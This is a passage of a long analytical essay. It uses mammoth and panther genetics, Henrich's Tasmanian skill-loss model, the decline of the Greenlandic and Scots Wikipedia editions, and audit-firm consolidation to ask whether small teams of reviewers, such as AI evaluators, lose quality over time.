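In 2024 Marianne Dehasque and colleagues published a study of 21 mammoth genomes. According to Smithsonian magazine's *What Killed the Last Woolly Mammoths?*, 14 came from the island and ranged from 9,219 to 4,333 years old, and the other seven came from the mainland. In ThePrint's *Did inbreeding cause the woolly mammoth's extinction?*, Dehasque and her co-author Love Dalén write that the island population began with only eight breeding animals, grew to about 300 within 20 generations and then stayed at that size, with almost no change in how inbred the animals were. They also report that the most harmful mutations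 gradually became rarer, while mildly harmful ones accumulated. Inbreeding kept damaging the animals' health for hundreds of generations, according to Stockholm University's *New genetic study reveals the woolly mammoths' journey towards extinction*.

Both studies found that mild mutations built up on the island. They differ over how severe the founding crash was and, more importantly, over whether the mutations explain the extinction. Dalén thinks a chance event killed the mammoths. Dehasque suggested a disease outbreak, a big fire or a year or two of scarce food, according to Advanced Science News.

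A stable population doesn't by itself rule out a meltdown, because the models also predict a long stable period before a short decline. But Science News' *The last woolly mammoths offer new clues* reports that the team could not study the mammoths' last 300 years, which it equates to roughly five generations, and the decline would have to fit into that gap. (Other accounts put the island's whole history at about 200 generations, which would make the gap about ten generations.) In the previous section's example of Lansch-Justen and colleagues' formula, a population took 53 generations to fall from 1,000 to one. That example is for asexual organisms, but at 30 years per generation, a mammoth decline of the same length would have begun roughly 1,600 years before the end, and the youngest genomes should have shown some sign of it.

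A weaker genetic explanation is still possible, in which mild mutations made the herd less able to withstand a disease or a bad winter. The evolutionary biologist Vincent Lynch (not Michael Lynch, who helped develop the meltdown model) told Science News that the study was "really good evidence against the meltdown model" but did not completely exclude it. Rogers similarly told Black (2024), in *What killed the last woolly mammoths?*, that the mutations did not help the mammoths but did not fully explain their extinction. Patrícia Pečnerová, one of Dehasque's co-authors, now says that the meltdown explanation she gave in her doctoral thesis "was wrong".

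The island may also have made the mammoths' mutations less harmful. It had no predators and no other grazing animals to compete with them for food, so a mammoth in poor health could still live long enough to breed.

### How purging works

The loss of the worst mutations on Wrangel Island is an example of purging. Many harmful gene variants are recessive, so they do little damage unless an animal inherits two copies. Suppose 1 percent of the copies of a gene are a lethal recessive variant. In a large population that mates at random, one newborn in 10,000 inherits two copies and dies. When brothers mate with sisters, about 26 in 10,000 of their offspring do. Inbreeding therefore exposes the variant to selection about 26 times as often, and each death removes two copies.

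Purging requires deaths, and it works poorly on mild mutations. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, in a population with an effective size of 300, drift overwhelms selection when a variant lowers fitness by less than about one part in 600. This fits the pattern on Wrangel Island. Purging therefore can't be relied on to prevent a meltdown, since it leaves behind the mild mutations that drive the process.

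Purging can also take a long time. *Inference of natural selection from ancient DNA* describes unfinished work on killer whales from Iceland and Norway, whose ancestral population crashed during the last ice age. A comparison with a 7,500-year-old whale from Denmark suggests that most of the purging happened after the ice age ended.

### Compensation and drift robustness

Small populations can also recover some of the fitness they lose. A compensatory mutation offsets the harm from an earlier one without reversing it, as when a change in one protein helps it fit a damaged partner. *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* (2011) describes yeast strains that mutate so fast they would normally die out. Some survived because further mutations lowered their mutation rate. But Rogers and Slatkin point out that a population that has lost a whole stretch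 of DNA is unlikely to regain it by mutation, and that small populations adapt slowly.

Thomas LaBar and Christoph Adami found another kind of protection, which they call drift robustness. For *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (2017), they used Avida, software in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processing time. They evolved 100 populations of 100 programs each and 100 populations of 10,000 each for 100,000 generations, then tested every possible single mutation in the most common program from each population.

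| Effect of a single mutation | From populations of 100 | From populations of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2.6% | 0.08% |
| None | 40% | 26% |
| Lowers fitness by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Lowers fitness by 5% or more, but not lethal | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Lethal | 33% | 37% |

The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up to 100 percent. Programs from small populations had far fewer possible mutations that were slightly harmful, the kind that drift can spread. To see whether this protected them, LaBar and Adami put every program through 1,000 generations in new populations of only 50. Programs from small populations typically lost 1 percent of their fitness, compared with 6 percent for those from large populations.

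The explanation lies in which improvements a small population can keep. Suppose that a program can reach a high level of fitness through several small improvements, or a slightly lower level through one big improvement. A large population can hold on to all the small improvements. A small population keeps losing them to drift, but selection is strong enough to preserve the big one. LaBar and Adami calculate the population size below which the second design wins:

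*N* = 1 + (*n* − 1) × ln(1/κ) / (2ε)

Here *n* is the number of small improvements, ε is how much less fit the robust design is, and κ is the rate of helpful mutations divided by their average benefit. If κ is 0.01 and the robust design is 1 percent less fit, the critical size is about 231 for two small improvements and 922 for five. If the robust design is 10 percent less fit, the critical size for two improvements falls to 24. Small populations therefore become robust only when robustness reduces fitness very little. A small team of evaluators might likewise do better with a few crude tests that fail visibly than with many subtle ones that it can't maintain.

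The table also suggests why decline can slow. Helpful mutations were about 30 times as common among the programs from small populations, presumably because those programs had more room for improvement. If every program had one new mutation per generation, a population of 100 would produce about 2.6 helpful ones and a population of 10,000 about eight, only about three times as many despite being 100 times as large.

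Despite their drift robustness, the small populations were still less fit than the large ones. Their programs started with a typical fitness of 1.85, compared with 2.05 for programs from large populations. After a 1 percent loss for the small populations' programs and a 6 percent loss for the large populations', the figures would be about 1.83 and 1.93. More importantly, slower programs in Avida lose out to faster ones, but slowness doesn't shrink the population as a whole. The experiment therefore leaves out the step that turns accumulating mutations into a meltdown, in which declining fitness makes the population smaller.

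Very small Avida populations do die out, but from lethal mutations rather than mild ones. LaBar and Adami studied populations of 5 to 25 programs in *Genome Size and the Extinction of Small Populations*. Some offspring carried mutations that stopped them from reproducing, but they still took up space that a working program could have used. At the lower of two mutation rates, populations died out more often when their programs could grow longer, because a longer program has more places where a mutation can be lethal.

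### Genetic rescue of the Florida panther

By the mid-1990s, hunting and habitat loss had reduced the Florida panther, a population of pumas, to about 20 to 30 animals. Many had heart defects, abnormal sperm or undescended testicles. Forecasts put extinction 25 to 40 years away unless new animals arrived. In 1995 wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas. *Multi-generational benefits of genetic rescue* (Onorato, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) followed the results over five generations.

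| Measure | Panthers born before the rescue | Latest group born after it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective population size | 2.7 | 62.1 |
| Kinked tail | 85% | 22% |
| Cowlick on the back | 85% | 19% |
| Undescended testicles (males) | 55% | 7% |

The Florida panther population grew more than fivefold. A count in 2015 found at least 119 adults and near-adults, and the 2023 estimate was 120 to 230. Only five of the eight females brought from Texas are known to have bred, and they produced at least 20 young. Five breeding migrants were enough in this case, but nobody knows whether fewer would have been.

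The rescue was controversial. According to *Why Not the Best?*, a 2005 article on the science behind panther conservation, several papers had argued that the defects had little effect on survival and that the panthers didn't need outside genes. Comparing panthers that lived in Florida at the same time gives better evidence than a rise in numbers after 1995, since other conditions could also have improved. Kittens with more Texas ancestry were more likely to survive, and adults showed a similar trend.

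Aguilar-Gómez, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic rescue of Florida panthers reduced homozygosity*, looked for the reason in the animals' genomes. The Texas genes had not reduced the number of harmful variants per panther, and mutations that disable a gene had become more common. But panthers now less often had two copies of the same harmful variant, so the damage was masked, though not removed. The proportion of the genome in long stretches where both copies were identical fell from 63 to 28 percent.

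Masking may not last. In simulations where the effective population size stays at 50, fitness rises sharply after the migrants arrive and falls again within 20 generations (about 90 years for panthers). After 100 generations, the rescued population is only slightly fitter than one that received no migrants. Aguilar-Gómez and colleagues conclude that the panthers will need continued management, and perhaps more migrants.

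The panther is better evidence than the mammoth that inherited damage can keep a wild population small. But the panther population was not clearly in a mutational meltdown. People caused the original decline, and much of the harm came from inbreeding, which exposed old recessive variants, rather than from new variants becoming fixed at an accelerating rate.

### Diversity or harmful mutations?

In 2021 conservation geneticists argued publicly over what to protect. Some held that genetic diversity across the whole genome matters most, because low diversity is a sign of inbreeding and leaves a population less able to adapt. Others replied that most of this diversity has no effect on survival, so conservationists should pay more attention to harmful mutations.

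The disagreement affects which animals to choose for a rescue. Animals from a large population bring the most diversity, but they also carry hidden harmful variants. The harm from these could outweigh the benefit if the rescued population has been small for long enough to purge its own.

The panther genomes support part of each position. The rescue worked by increasing diversity, as the first side would expect. But in the simulations, rescue had very little effect unless some of the harmful variants were recessive, so the benefit of diversity depended on which mutations the population carried. Aguilar-Gómez and colleagues recommend checking the harmful variants of both donors and recipients before any rescue. The Wrangel mammoths lived with low diversity for 6,000 years, which shows that it does not reliably predict how soon a population will die out. But the mutational drought that Mawass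 and colleagues found in their models of small populations supports the concern about adaptation.

### Proving a meltdown in the wild

Evidence from the woolly rhinoceros also points to a sudden extinction. *Genome Shows no Recent Inbreeding in Near-Extinction Woolly Rhinoceros Sample* (Guðjónsdóttir, Lord and colleagues, 2026) reports a genome recovered from meat in the stomach of a frozen wolf puppy. The rhinoceros lived about 14,400 years ago, roughly 400 years before its species disappeared. Compared with two woolly rhinoceroses that lived earlier, it showed no sign of a shrinking population, recent inbreeding or a build-up of harmful mutations. One genome can't represent a whole species, and 400 years is about 33 rhinoceros generations, long enough for a steep decline. But mutations accumulate over a long time before a meltdown, so some of that build-up should have been visible in an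 animal that lived this close to the extinction.

Mathematical models show that the full loop can occur, and the yeast experiment shows that inherited damage can drive a laboratory population to extinction. It is less certain that a meltdown has killed a wild population. To establish that, researchers would need a series of samples showing that harmful mutations accumulated first, survival or births then fell, and mutations accumulated faster as numbers dropped. They would also have to rule out disease, hunting and changes in habitat as the main cause. The Wrangel mammoths have left one of the best series of genomes of any extinct population, but it ends about 300 years before the population died out.

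## Loss of skills in small human groups: the Tasmanian model

Evaluators learn their work from other people, so a model of teaching should fit them better than a model of genes. Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) presents such a model to explain why the people of Tasmania had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the Australian mainland when Europeans arrived. In the model, a small group can lose a difficult skill even though every learner copies the best practitioner.

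### How a group loses a skill

Suppose that *N* people make fishing nets, and each learner copies the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, because they can't pick up everything the teacher knows by watching. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.

Henrich describes the copying with two numbers. Alpha (α) is the gap between the teacher's skill level and the level a learner most often reaches. Beta (β) is the spread of outcomes around that most common level. He assumes that the outcomes follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The tail raises the average outcome 0.577β above the most common one, so the average learner falls short of the teacher by α − 0.577β.

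On this curve, the best of *N* people is typically β ln *N* above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Copying the best therefore raises the next generation's average by β ln *N*, and imperfect copying lowers it by α − 0.577β. The net change in average skill per generation is:

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

If α is 5 points and β is 1, a group of 200 gains about 0.9 points per generation and a group of 30 loses about 1.0. The skill holds steady when the change is zero, which gives a critical group size:

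critical *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

| α/β | Critical group size | Learners who surpass their teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 1 in 21 |
| 5 | 83 | 1 in 149 |
| 7 | 616 | 1 in 1,097 |
| 9 | 4,550 | 1 in 8,100 |

Harder skills have a higher α/β and need larger groups. Each extra unit of α/β multiplies the critical group size by about 2.7. A group is worst off when all its learners get a skill wrong in the same way. If they misunderstand the teacher in different ways, one of them is more likely to stumble on an improvement.

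The losses don't depend on genetic drift or its cultural equivalent, in which a practice disappears because the few people who knew it happened to teach nobody. Henrich argues that such chance losses would not fall mainly on the hardest skills, and that people could later reinvent what they had lost. In his model, someone may well reinvent the net, but a group below the critical size will lose it again.

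In Henrich's model, however, losing skill does not make the group smaller. Skill declines until people are left with techniques they can sustain, and then the decline stops. Henrich says only that population and skill probably affect each other and that the interaction needs study. His model therefore offers a reason why a small pool of evaluators might maintain its methods less well than a large one, but it lacks the step in which errors shrink the pool.

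### The Tasmanian evidence

Rising seas separated Tasmania from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich starts from an estimate that 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. He leaves out children, halves the number of adults because men and women did different work, and arrives at 800 to 1,000 people who could learn a given craft from one another. A pool of 1,000 can sustain skills with α/β up to about 7.5, and a pool of 4,000 up to about 8.9. If isolation cut the pool from 4,000 to 1,000, skills with α/β between those values would start to decay, while easier ones would continue to improve.

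The archaeological record seemed to show this mixture. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago. Fish had supplied perhaps a fifth of the meat in the Tasmanian diet, but fish bones disappear from the record by 3,800 years ago. Stone tools, meanwhile, became smaller and finer. Europeans recorded about 24 items in the Tasmanian toolkit, whereas Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more.

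A cold climate doesn't seem to explain the difference. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar or harsher climate and had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn clothing. Their population was also at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

The anthropologist Dwight Read challenged Henrich's account in 2006. In *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a later paper in the exchange, Read accepts the mathematics but argues that applying it to hunter-gatherers requires an invalid assumption, and that the model's predictions conflict with what anthropologists know about hunter-gatherers' tools. Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, object that the model works only with implausibly high levels of skill. They prefer the risk hypothesis that people build tools with more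 parts because such tools work better, and do so most where a failed hunt is most dangerous.

The complaint about skill levels is partly justified. In a group of 1,000, Henrich's curve puts the best practitioner more than five standard deviations above the average, compared with about 3.2 on an ordinary bell curve. But Krist Vaesen, another critic, reran the model with a bell curve in 2012 and still found that group size had an effect, though a weaker one.

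A more damaging objection is that the Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, the reverse of what the model predicts. According to *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016), bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one only requires breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. Even the fishing is in doubt, because one archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop.

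Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to Vaesen later in 2016, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but left most of the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, adding that the theory depends little on one case. They noted that a simple part can matter to a larger technology. Some of the lost bone tools, for example, may have been used to sew warm clothes. That is possible, but it is much less direct evidence than a record of difficult skills disappearing one after another would be. Tasmania is a useful illustration of the model but rather poor evidence for it.

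### Whether people copy the best

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people learn the way Henrich assumes. In most small societies for which they found evidence, children learn crafts mainly from their parents. In simulations, group size had no effect when learners copied only their parents or followed the most common practice. When learners copied people at random, group size mattered only within a certain range.

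In his 2004 paper, Henrich had already considered learners who copy the best practitioner a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the change in skill by *p*, so at *p* = 0.1 skill rises or falls a tenth as fast, but the critical group size stays the same. Group size stops mattering only if *p* is zero. The formula optimistically assumes that no skill is lost when learners copy their parents.

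There is decent evidence that *p* is above zero. Henrich and colleagues describe a common pattern in which children first learn from their parents and later copy someone better, if they meet one. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but the researchers also reported that young men learned to hunt elephants from great hunters.

The comparisons between societies are harder to interpret. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex toolkits, such as the risk of food shortage. Only two of the eight supported an effect of population size. Henrich and colleagues object that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that one contained no test. They also argue that studies should measure how many people learn from one another rather than census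 population, because a small band in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a large pool of learners.

That objection is reasonable, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since a critic would have to measure contact between groups thousands of years ago. The results seem to differ by way of life. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and complex tools, even after allowing for the risk of food shortage. Mark Collard is also one of Vaesen's co-authors, so he has published findings on both sides of the dispute.

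### Experiments on group size

In a laboratory, researchers can set the size of a group and see who learns from whom. "Bigger groups make better tools," an article in *Science News Explores*, describes a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues with 366 male students. The students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. In each of 15 rounds, a player could make an arrowhead, which was easy but earned little, or a fishing net, which was harder but earned more. All the groups had seen how to make both.

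| Group size | Number of groups | Groups with no net-makers at the end | Number expected if players acted independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

More than half the pairs lost the net, compared with one in twelve of the largest groups. Most of this difference arises because a group of 16 has 16 chances that someone will keep making nets, while a pair has only two. The last column shows this effect, using the estimate in *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) that a player alone would have had an 80 percent chance of making only arrowheads.

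Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex replied that they had estimated the individual chance wrongly, and that having more chances is the main way group size is supposed to help. But Henrich's model also requires other people to learn from whoever kept the skill. Individual players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a skill is less likely to die out in a larger group, but weak evidence that the average member becomes more skilled.

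In an experiment published in 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues passed difficult tasks, such as tying complex knots, down a chain of learners. Each generation had either one learner, who could watch one predecessor, or five learners, who could watch five. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, reports markedly greater progress with five. The number of learners and the number of predecessors changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

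An earlier experiment by Caldwell and Millen, however, found no benefit from larger groups, which Henrich and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of the task. Derex and Robert Boyd had players develop a virtual remedy for a virus, either by improving existing ingredients or by combining discoveries. *Electronic Specifier*'s "More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology" reports that letting everyone see everyone else's work was not always best. This is probably because people who can all see the leading solution abandon different approaches that they might later have combined.

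Outside the laboratory, the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. According to Henrich and colleagues, the weavers' skills followed the Gumbel curve, and Bell's estimates of α and β made a loss of skill plausible if the instructors were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact and began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

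### A small team that trains its own recruits

Some of an evaluator's work is a craft in this sense. A good tester notices when a model's answers have become oddly uniform or a score is suspiciously neat, but may find it hard to explain how. An isolated team of ten that passed on such skills by example could sustain only those with α/β below about 2.9. At that threshold, roughly one recruit in 18 surpasses the teacher. At α/β = 5, the team's average skill would fall by about 2.1β with each generation of recruits. These figures are illustrative because nobody appears to have measured α or β for evaluators. A team that exchanges staff or works closely with others belongs to a larger pool than its own members.

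Much of the evaluators' work relies on tools that can be copied exactly, rather than on craft. A recruit who runs the team's grading script gets an exact copy, so α and β are both zero and nothing is lost, whatever the size of the team. But exact copying also produces no accidental improvements, and it passes on any fault in the script unchanged. It therefore removes the kind of loss that Henrich describes and makes evaluators' errors more like mutations, which offspring inherit whole.

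Written methods and recordings fall between these extremes, and their effect depends on whether they reduce α or β more. Suppose a manual lowers α from 5 to 3 and leaves β at 1. The critical group size falls from 83 to 11. If the manual also makes everyone work in the same way, so that β falls to 0.4, the critical size rises to about 1,000. The team of ten would then lose about 1.8 points of skill per generation instead of 2.1, but it would need far more people to stop the loss.

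The contents of the records also matter. *Social Learners Require Process Information to Outperform Individual Learners* (Derex, Godelle and Raymond, 2012) found that people who learned from others outperformed people working alone only if they could see how the others had made something, and not just the finished product. Old evaluation reports are finished products, so a recording of an experienced tester working through a suspicious transcript would be more useful to a recruit.

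Henrich's learners can tell who is best, because a good net catches fish, but evaluators often can't. An evaluator who misses a fault may never find out, and neither will the recruits who choose that evaluator as a teacher. Henrich's paper also models skills that learners can't observe directly, in which case they copy whoever is most successful. Copying then favours better practice only in proportion to how much the skill contributes to visible success. If recruits copied the most confident or senior tester instead of the most accurate, a larger team might preserve its skills no better than a small one.

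Vaesen and colleagues point out that people can also make up for lost skill by practising more. A team of evaluators could practise on tests with known faults hidden in them, and the results would also show recruits whose work is worth copying.

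## Greenlandic Wikipedia, which had almost no reviewers

Volunteers write and check each of Wikipedia's more than 340 active language editions separately. The volunteers of one edition are therefore a pool of reviewers, and in some small editions hardly any of them can read the language. In September 2025 Wikipedia's Language Committee, which decides whether to open or close editions, agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. People had been filling it with machine-translated nonsense, and there was only one active administrator to delete it.

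### How the edition came to close

Greenlandic has about 57,000 speakers, most of them Inuit in Greenland. The Greenlandic Wikipedia began around 2003. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study the language, took over the edition about four years before it closed. When he took over, it had about 1,500 articles, with hundreds of contributors. He began by deleting almost all of the articles because he thought the edition could not survive otherwise.

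Hardly any of the contributors knew Greenlandic. A growing number pasted in the output of machine translators and could not tell that it was wrong. The magazine reported that one article gave the population of Canada as 41. The edition had hundreds of contributors, but its effective number of evaluators was probably close to one, since people who can't read a language all miss the same errors.

The committee gave its reasons on 12 September 2025, in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the edition had barely grown in five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translators, and later AI tools such as Google Translate, had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language". Wehr had been deleting this material, but he had no community to share the work. The committee also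 mentioned a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland. It accepted the proposal to close the edition and move what was left to the Incubator, a site for trial editions.

A shortage of reviewers can do this much damage without any feedback loop. Suppose visitors add ten faulty pages a week and one reviewer deletes eight. The backlog then grows by about a hundred pages a year for as long as the reviewer stays. In a meltdown, the backlog would discourage reviewers, so they would delete fewer pages each year and the backlog would grow faster and faster. The committee described an edition that never had a viable community, which sounds much more like a constant shortage.

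### The suspected translation loop

Machine translation may also create a larger feedback loop. Someone pastes a machine translation into Wikipedia, and a company collects the page as training text for its next translator, which learns the mistakes. People who paste in the new translator's output then spread those mistakes to more pages. Wikipedia is often one of the few public sources of text in a small language, so there may be little correct text to outweigh the errors.

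Errors in such a loop keep growing if each existing error leads, on average, to more than one new error. This ratio is α in Orgel's model of ageing cells. If a made-up word appears on 50 pages and the next translator puts it on 40 new ones, α is 0.8 and the errors level off. With 60 new pages, α is 1.2 and they keep growing. Nobody appears to have measured α for any language.

Researchers and journalists have measured parts of the loop. MIT Technology Review audited the Wikipedia edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. That figure doesn't measure how much of the text was wrong. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that machine translations make up most of the translated text on the web in less widely used languages. The more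 languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations tended to be. Much of this material seems to start as poor English text, written to earn advertising money and then translated in bulk.

There is also some evidence that AI models learn less from faulty pages. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024), a study of Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, cites a 2023 finding that models trained on articles produced by bots or translation templates did worse than models trained on articles written by people.

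Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues tested this more broadly in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) by removing text in the wrong script, exact copies and near-copies from every edition except the English one. This eliminated about 29 percent of articles and 12 percent of characters. Nearly all the discarded articles were near-copies, many of them written by bots. The filters can't detect a mistranslation in the right alphabet, so the 29 percent is not an estimate of how many articles contain language errors.

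The researchers trained small models in 50 languages, on either the filtered or the unfiltered text, and tested how well they identified the topic of a passage. Most scores differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the discarded text had contributed little. In Cebuano, a Philippine language whose Wikipedia is about 99 percent bot-written, the model trained on filtered text did 12 percent better.

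Developers working with a small language may have to keep its bad pages. The Wikipedia edition in Acehnese, a language spoken in Indonesia, had only 13,000 articles, and filtering removed more than half of them. Filtering lowered the small model's score by 0.12, but it raised the score by 0.08 when the researchers instead adapted a larger model that had already learned other languages. A developer training a model from scratch might therefore do better to keep text that looks faulty, while one with a good existing model could discard it.

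These experiments tested only how pages affect models, and the models sorted text by topic instead of translating it. Nobody seems to have traced the full loop by showing that a machine translator learned a particular error from Wikipedia and that its users then added the error to new pages. The "doom spiral" in the magazine's headline is a reasonable conjecture about how the steps combine.

Faulty pages might also weaken the tools that could catch them. Tatariya and colleagues note that a language identification program developers use to sort web pages was trained on Wikipedia. If its Greenlandic examples were nonsense, it might accept more nonsense as Greenlandic. Some translation tests also use sentences from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) compared translation systems on one such test before and after a GPT model had processed the sentences. Most of the systems' scores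 went up, and in some cases their ranking was reversed.

The loop would weaken if machine translators learned from better text, and Greenlandic has some. Greenland's language secretariat has built searchable collections of text, dictionaries and spellcheckers. Polar Journal's *greenlandic ai translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) describes a tool that a Danish start-up built to translate articles for Sermitsiaq, Greenland's largest newspaper. The newspaper's editor had been sceptical because experts had long said that a computer could never learn the language. The newspaper's readers speak Greenlandic and will complain about bad translations, which gives it a reason to notice them that a passing Wikipedia contributor lacks.

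Inuktitut speakers are trying to keep this kind of control. Baker (2026), in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, reports that developers across the Inuit regions of Canada are continuing community-led work on language technology. They argue that communities need to own the technology to combat malicious uses of AI.

### Scots Wikipedia

A Wikipedia edition can also fill with errors without AI. On 25 August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager had written much of Scots Wikipedia. Scots is a close relative of English traditionally spoken in the Scottish lowlands. The teenager didn't speak it, and had written at least 20,000 articles, roughly a third of the edition, largely by using a dictionary to replace the words in English text one at a time.

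According to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, he openly rated his own Scots at two and later three out of five. His articles looked Scottish enough to satisfy the other people who monitored the edition, most of whom didn't speak the language either. Articles he had never touched were also full of bad Scots, so removing his work would not have fixed the edition.

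Several people had noticed problems much earlier. In 2008 the literary editor of a Scottish newspaper called the site "an absolute parody" at worst. By 2014 a Wikipedia editor had proposed closing it, believing it was a practical joke. Scots speakers had also complained for years, according to the Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020). These complaints had little effect until the Reddit post attracted international press coverage. Outside correction evidently requires both someone who can see the fault and someone willing to remove it, and an edition with almost no competent editors may have nobody to act on a complaint.

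After the story came out, more than 100 people, many of them Scots speakers, quickly offered to rewrite articles, and Michael Dempster, the director of the Scots Language Centre, helped to organise them. In the Centre's *Anent the Scots Wikipedia an Sunday's editathon*, one organiser describes, in Scots, what led to a group editing session. Wikipedia's volunteers discussed using a bot to undo affected articles in bulk and recruiting new administrators. The teenager apologised and stopped editing for a time.

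Much of the repair was deletion. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021, and had about 34,000 in November 2026. In *Scots Wiki*, Thomas (2021), the Wikimedia UK coordinator who supported the volunteers, praised the amount of work they had done but said that the project still faced challenges. The edition now has three administrators, compared with two active ones when the scandal broke.

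This was something like a genetic rescue, since newcomers brought knowledge that the edition had lost. The errors also had the opposite effect from the one a meltdown requires, because public embarrassment brought reviewers in, at least for a while. Greenland had no comparable group of volunteers to call on, since hardly anyone there had taken part and the committee saw little goodwill towards the project.

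### Did errors drive reviewers away?

Greenlandic Wikipedia's pool of reviewers almost certainly did not collapse, because the edition started with almost no reviewers and stayed that way. It had only one or two native contributors in twenty years.

Scots Wikipedia is a better test because it may once have had a few Scots speakers to lose. The Signpost reports that any real Scots-speaking community had left by 2012, so it matters when the teenager started editing. The Scots Language Centre says he started around 2008, when he was 12, but also that he was 19 in 2020. Those ages imply a start in about 2013, which matches the seven years of editing that The Signpost describes. If he started in 2013, the speakers had left before his errors arrived, and their absence allowed the errors to last. If he started in 2008, his articles could have helped drive them out. The later date fits the evidence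 better, though other people's bad Scots could still have put speakers off before then.

Both editions only partly met the remaining conditions for a meltdown. Errors kept arriving, but it isn't clear that they were passed on, because a bad article doesn't usually produce others unless someone copies it or a translator learns from it. People do copy some pages. Tatariya and colleagues found one text repeated for 48 municipalities in the edition in Dagbani, a language of Ghana. Both editions also received correction from outside, although it came late.

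The evidence that a smaller pool of reviewers removes fewer errors is mixed. Tatariya and colleagues put 113 Wikipedia editions in languages with very little available text in their highest quality group, which they take as a sign of dedicated moderators. They put the Swedish edition, which has 2.6 million articles, in the second-lowest group because bots wrote many of its pages. Their filters would miss fluent nonsense, so some of the 113 editions may be worse than they look. Still, a few people who know the language may well protect an edition better than a crowd who don't. According to The Signpost, even one or two active native speakers could have raised the alarm about the Scots edition years earlier.

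Severe mistakes can survive as well as mild ones if they look mild to the reviewers. A Greenlander would have seen at once that many of the articles were gibberish, but they survived because the people checking them couldn't read them. A team testing an AI system in a language that none of its members speak could miss equally glaring failures.

Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages and records who changed what and when, so someone could test directly whether faulty text drives fluent editors away. They would need to identify the fluent editors in a sample of small editions, date the arrival of faulty text, and check whether editors left sooner where there was more of it. They would also have to ask some of the editors why they left, since people stop volunteering for many other reasons.

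## Financial auditors: a few large firms and an outside inspector

Public companies must hire an outside accounting firm to check their accounts each year. The auditor tests records and samples of transactions, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are sound. Four firms audit most large US companies: Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). This small pool has lasted at its current size for more than twenty years. Congress created an inspector to re-examine some of the firms' work, so there is also a published count of errors that auditors missed.

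### From eight firms to four

In the 1980s there were eight large audit firms. Two mergers in 1989 left six, another in 1998 left five, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four. Andersen's client Enron, an energy company, had kept large debts off its books and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen employees had shredded Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, a jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing public companies in August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm, because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

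Mergers account for three of the four losses and bad audits for one. Even that one doesn't fit the meltdown analogy well. A harmful mutation weakens its carrier whether or not anyone notices it, whereas Andersen's mistakes did it little harm while they stayed hidden. Enron was one of its best-paying clients. The mistakes destroyed the firm only once they were discovered, and losing it then may have improved the average quality of the firms that remained. Most of Andersen's US clients and many of its staff moved to its rivals, so the country lost far less auditing capacity than losing one firm in five would suggest.

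Before 2002 the large firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. The reviewers may have shared Andersen's blind spots, or been reluctant to criticise a competitor when competitors would later review them.

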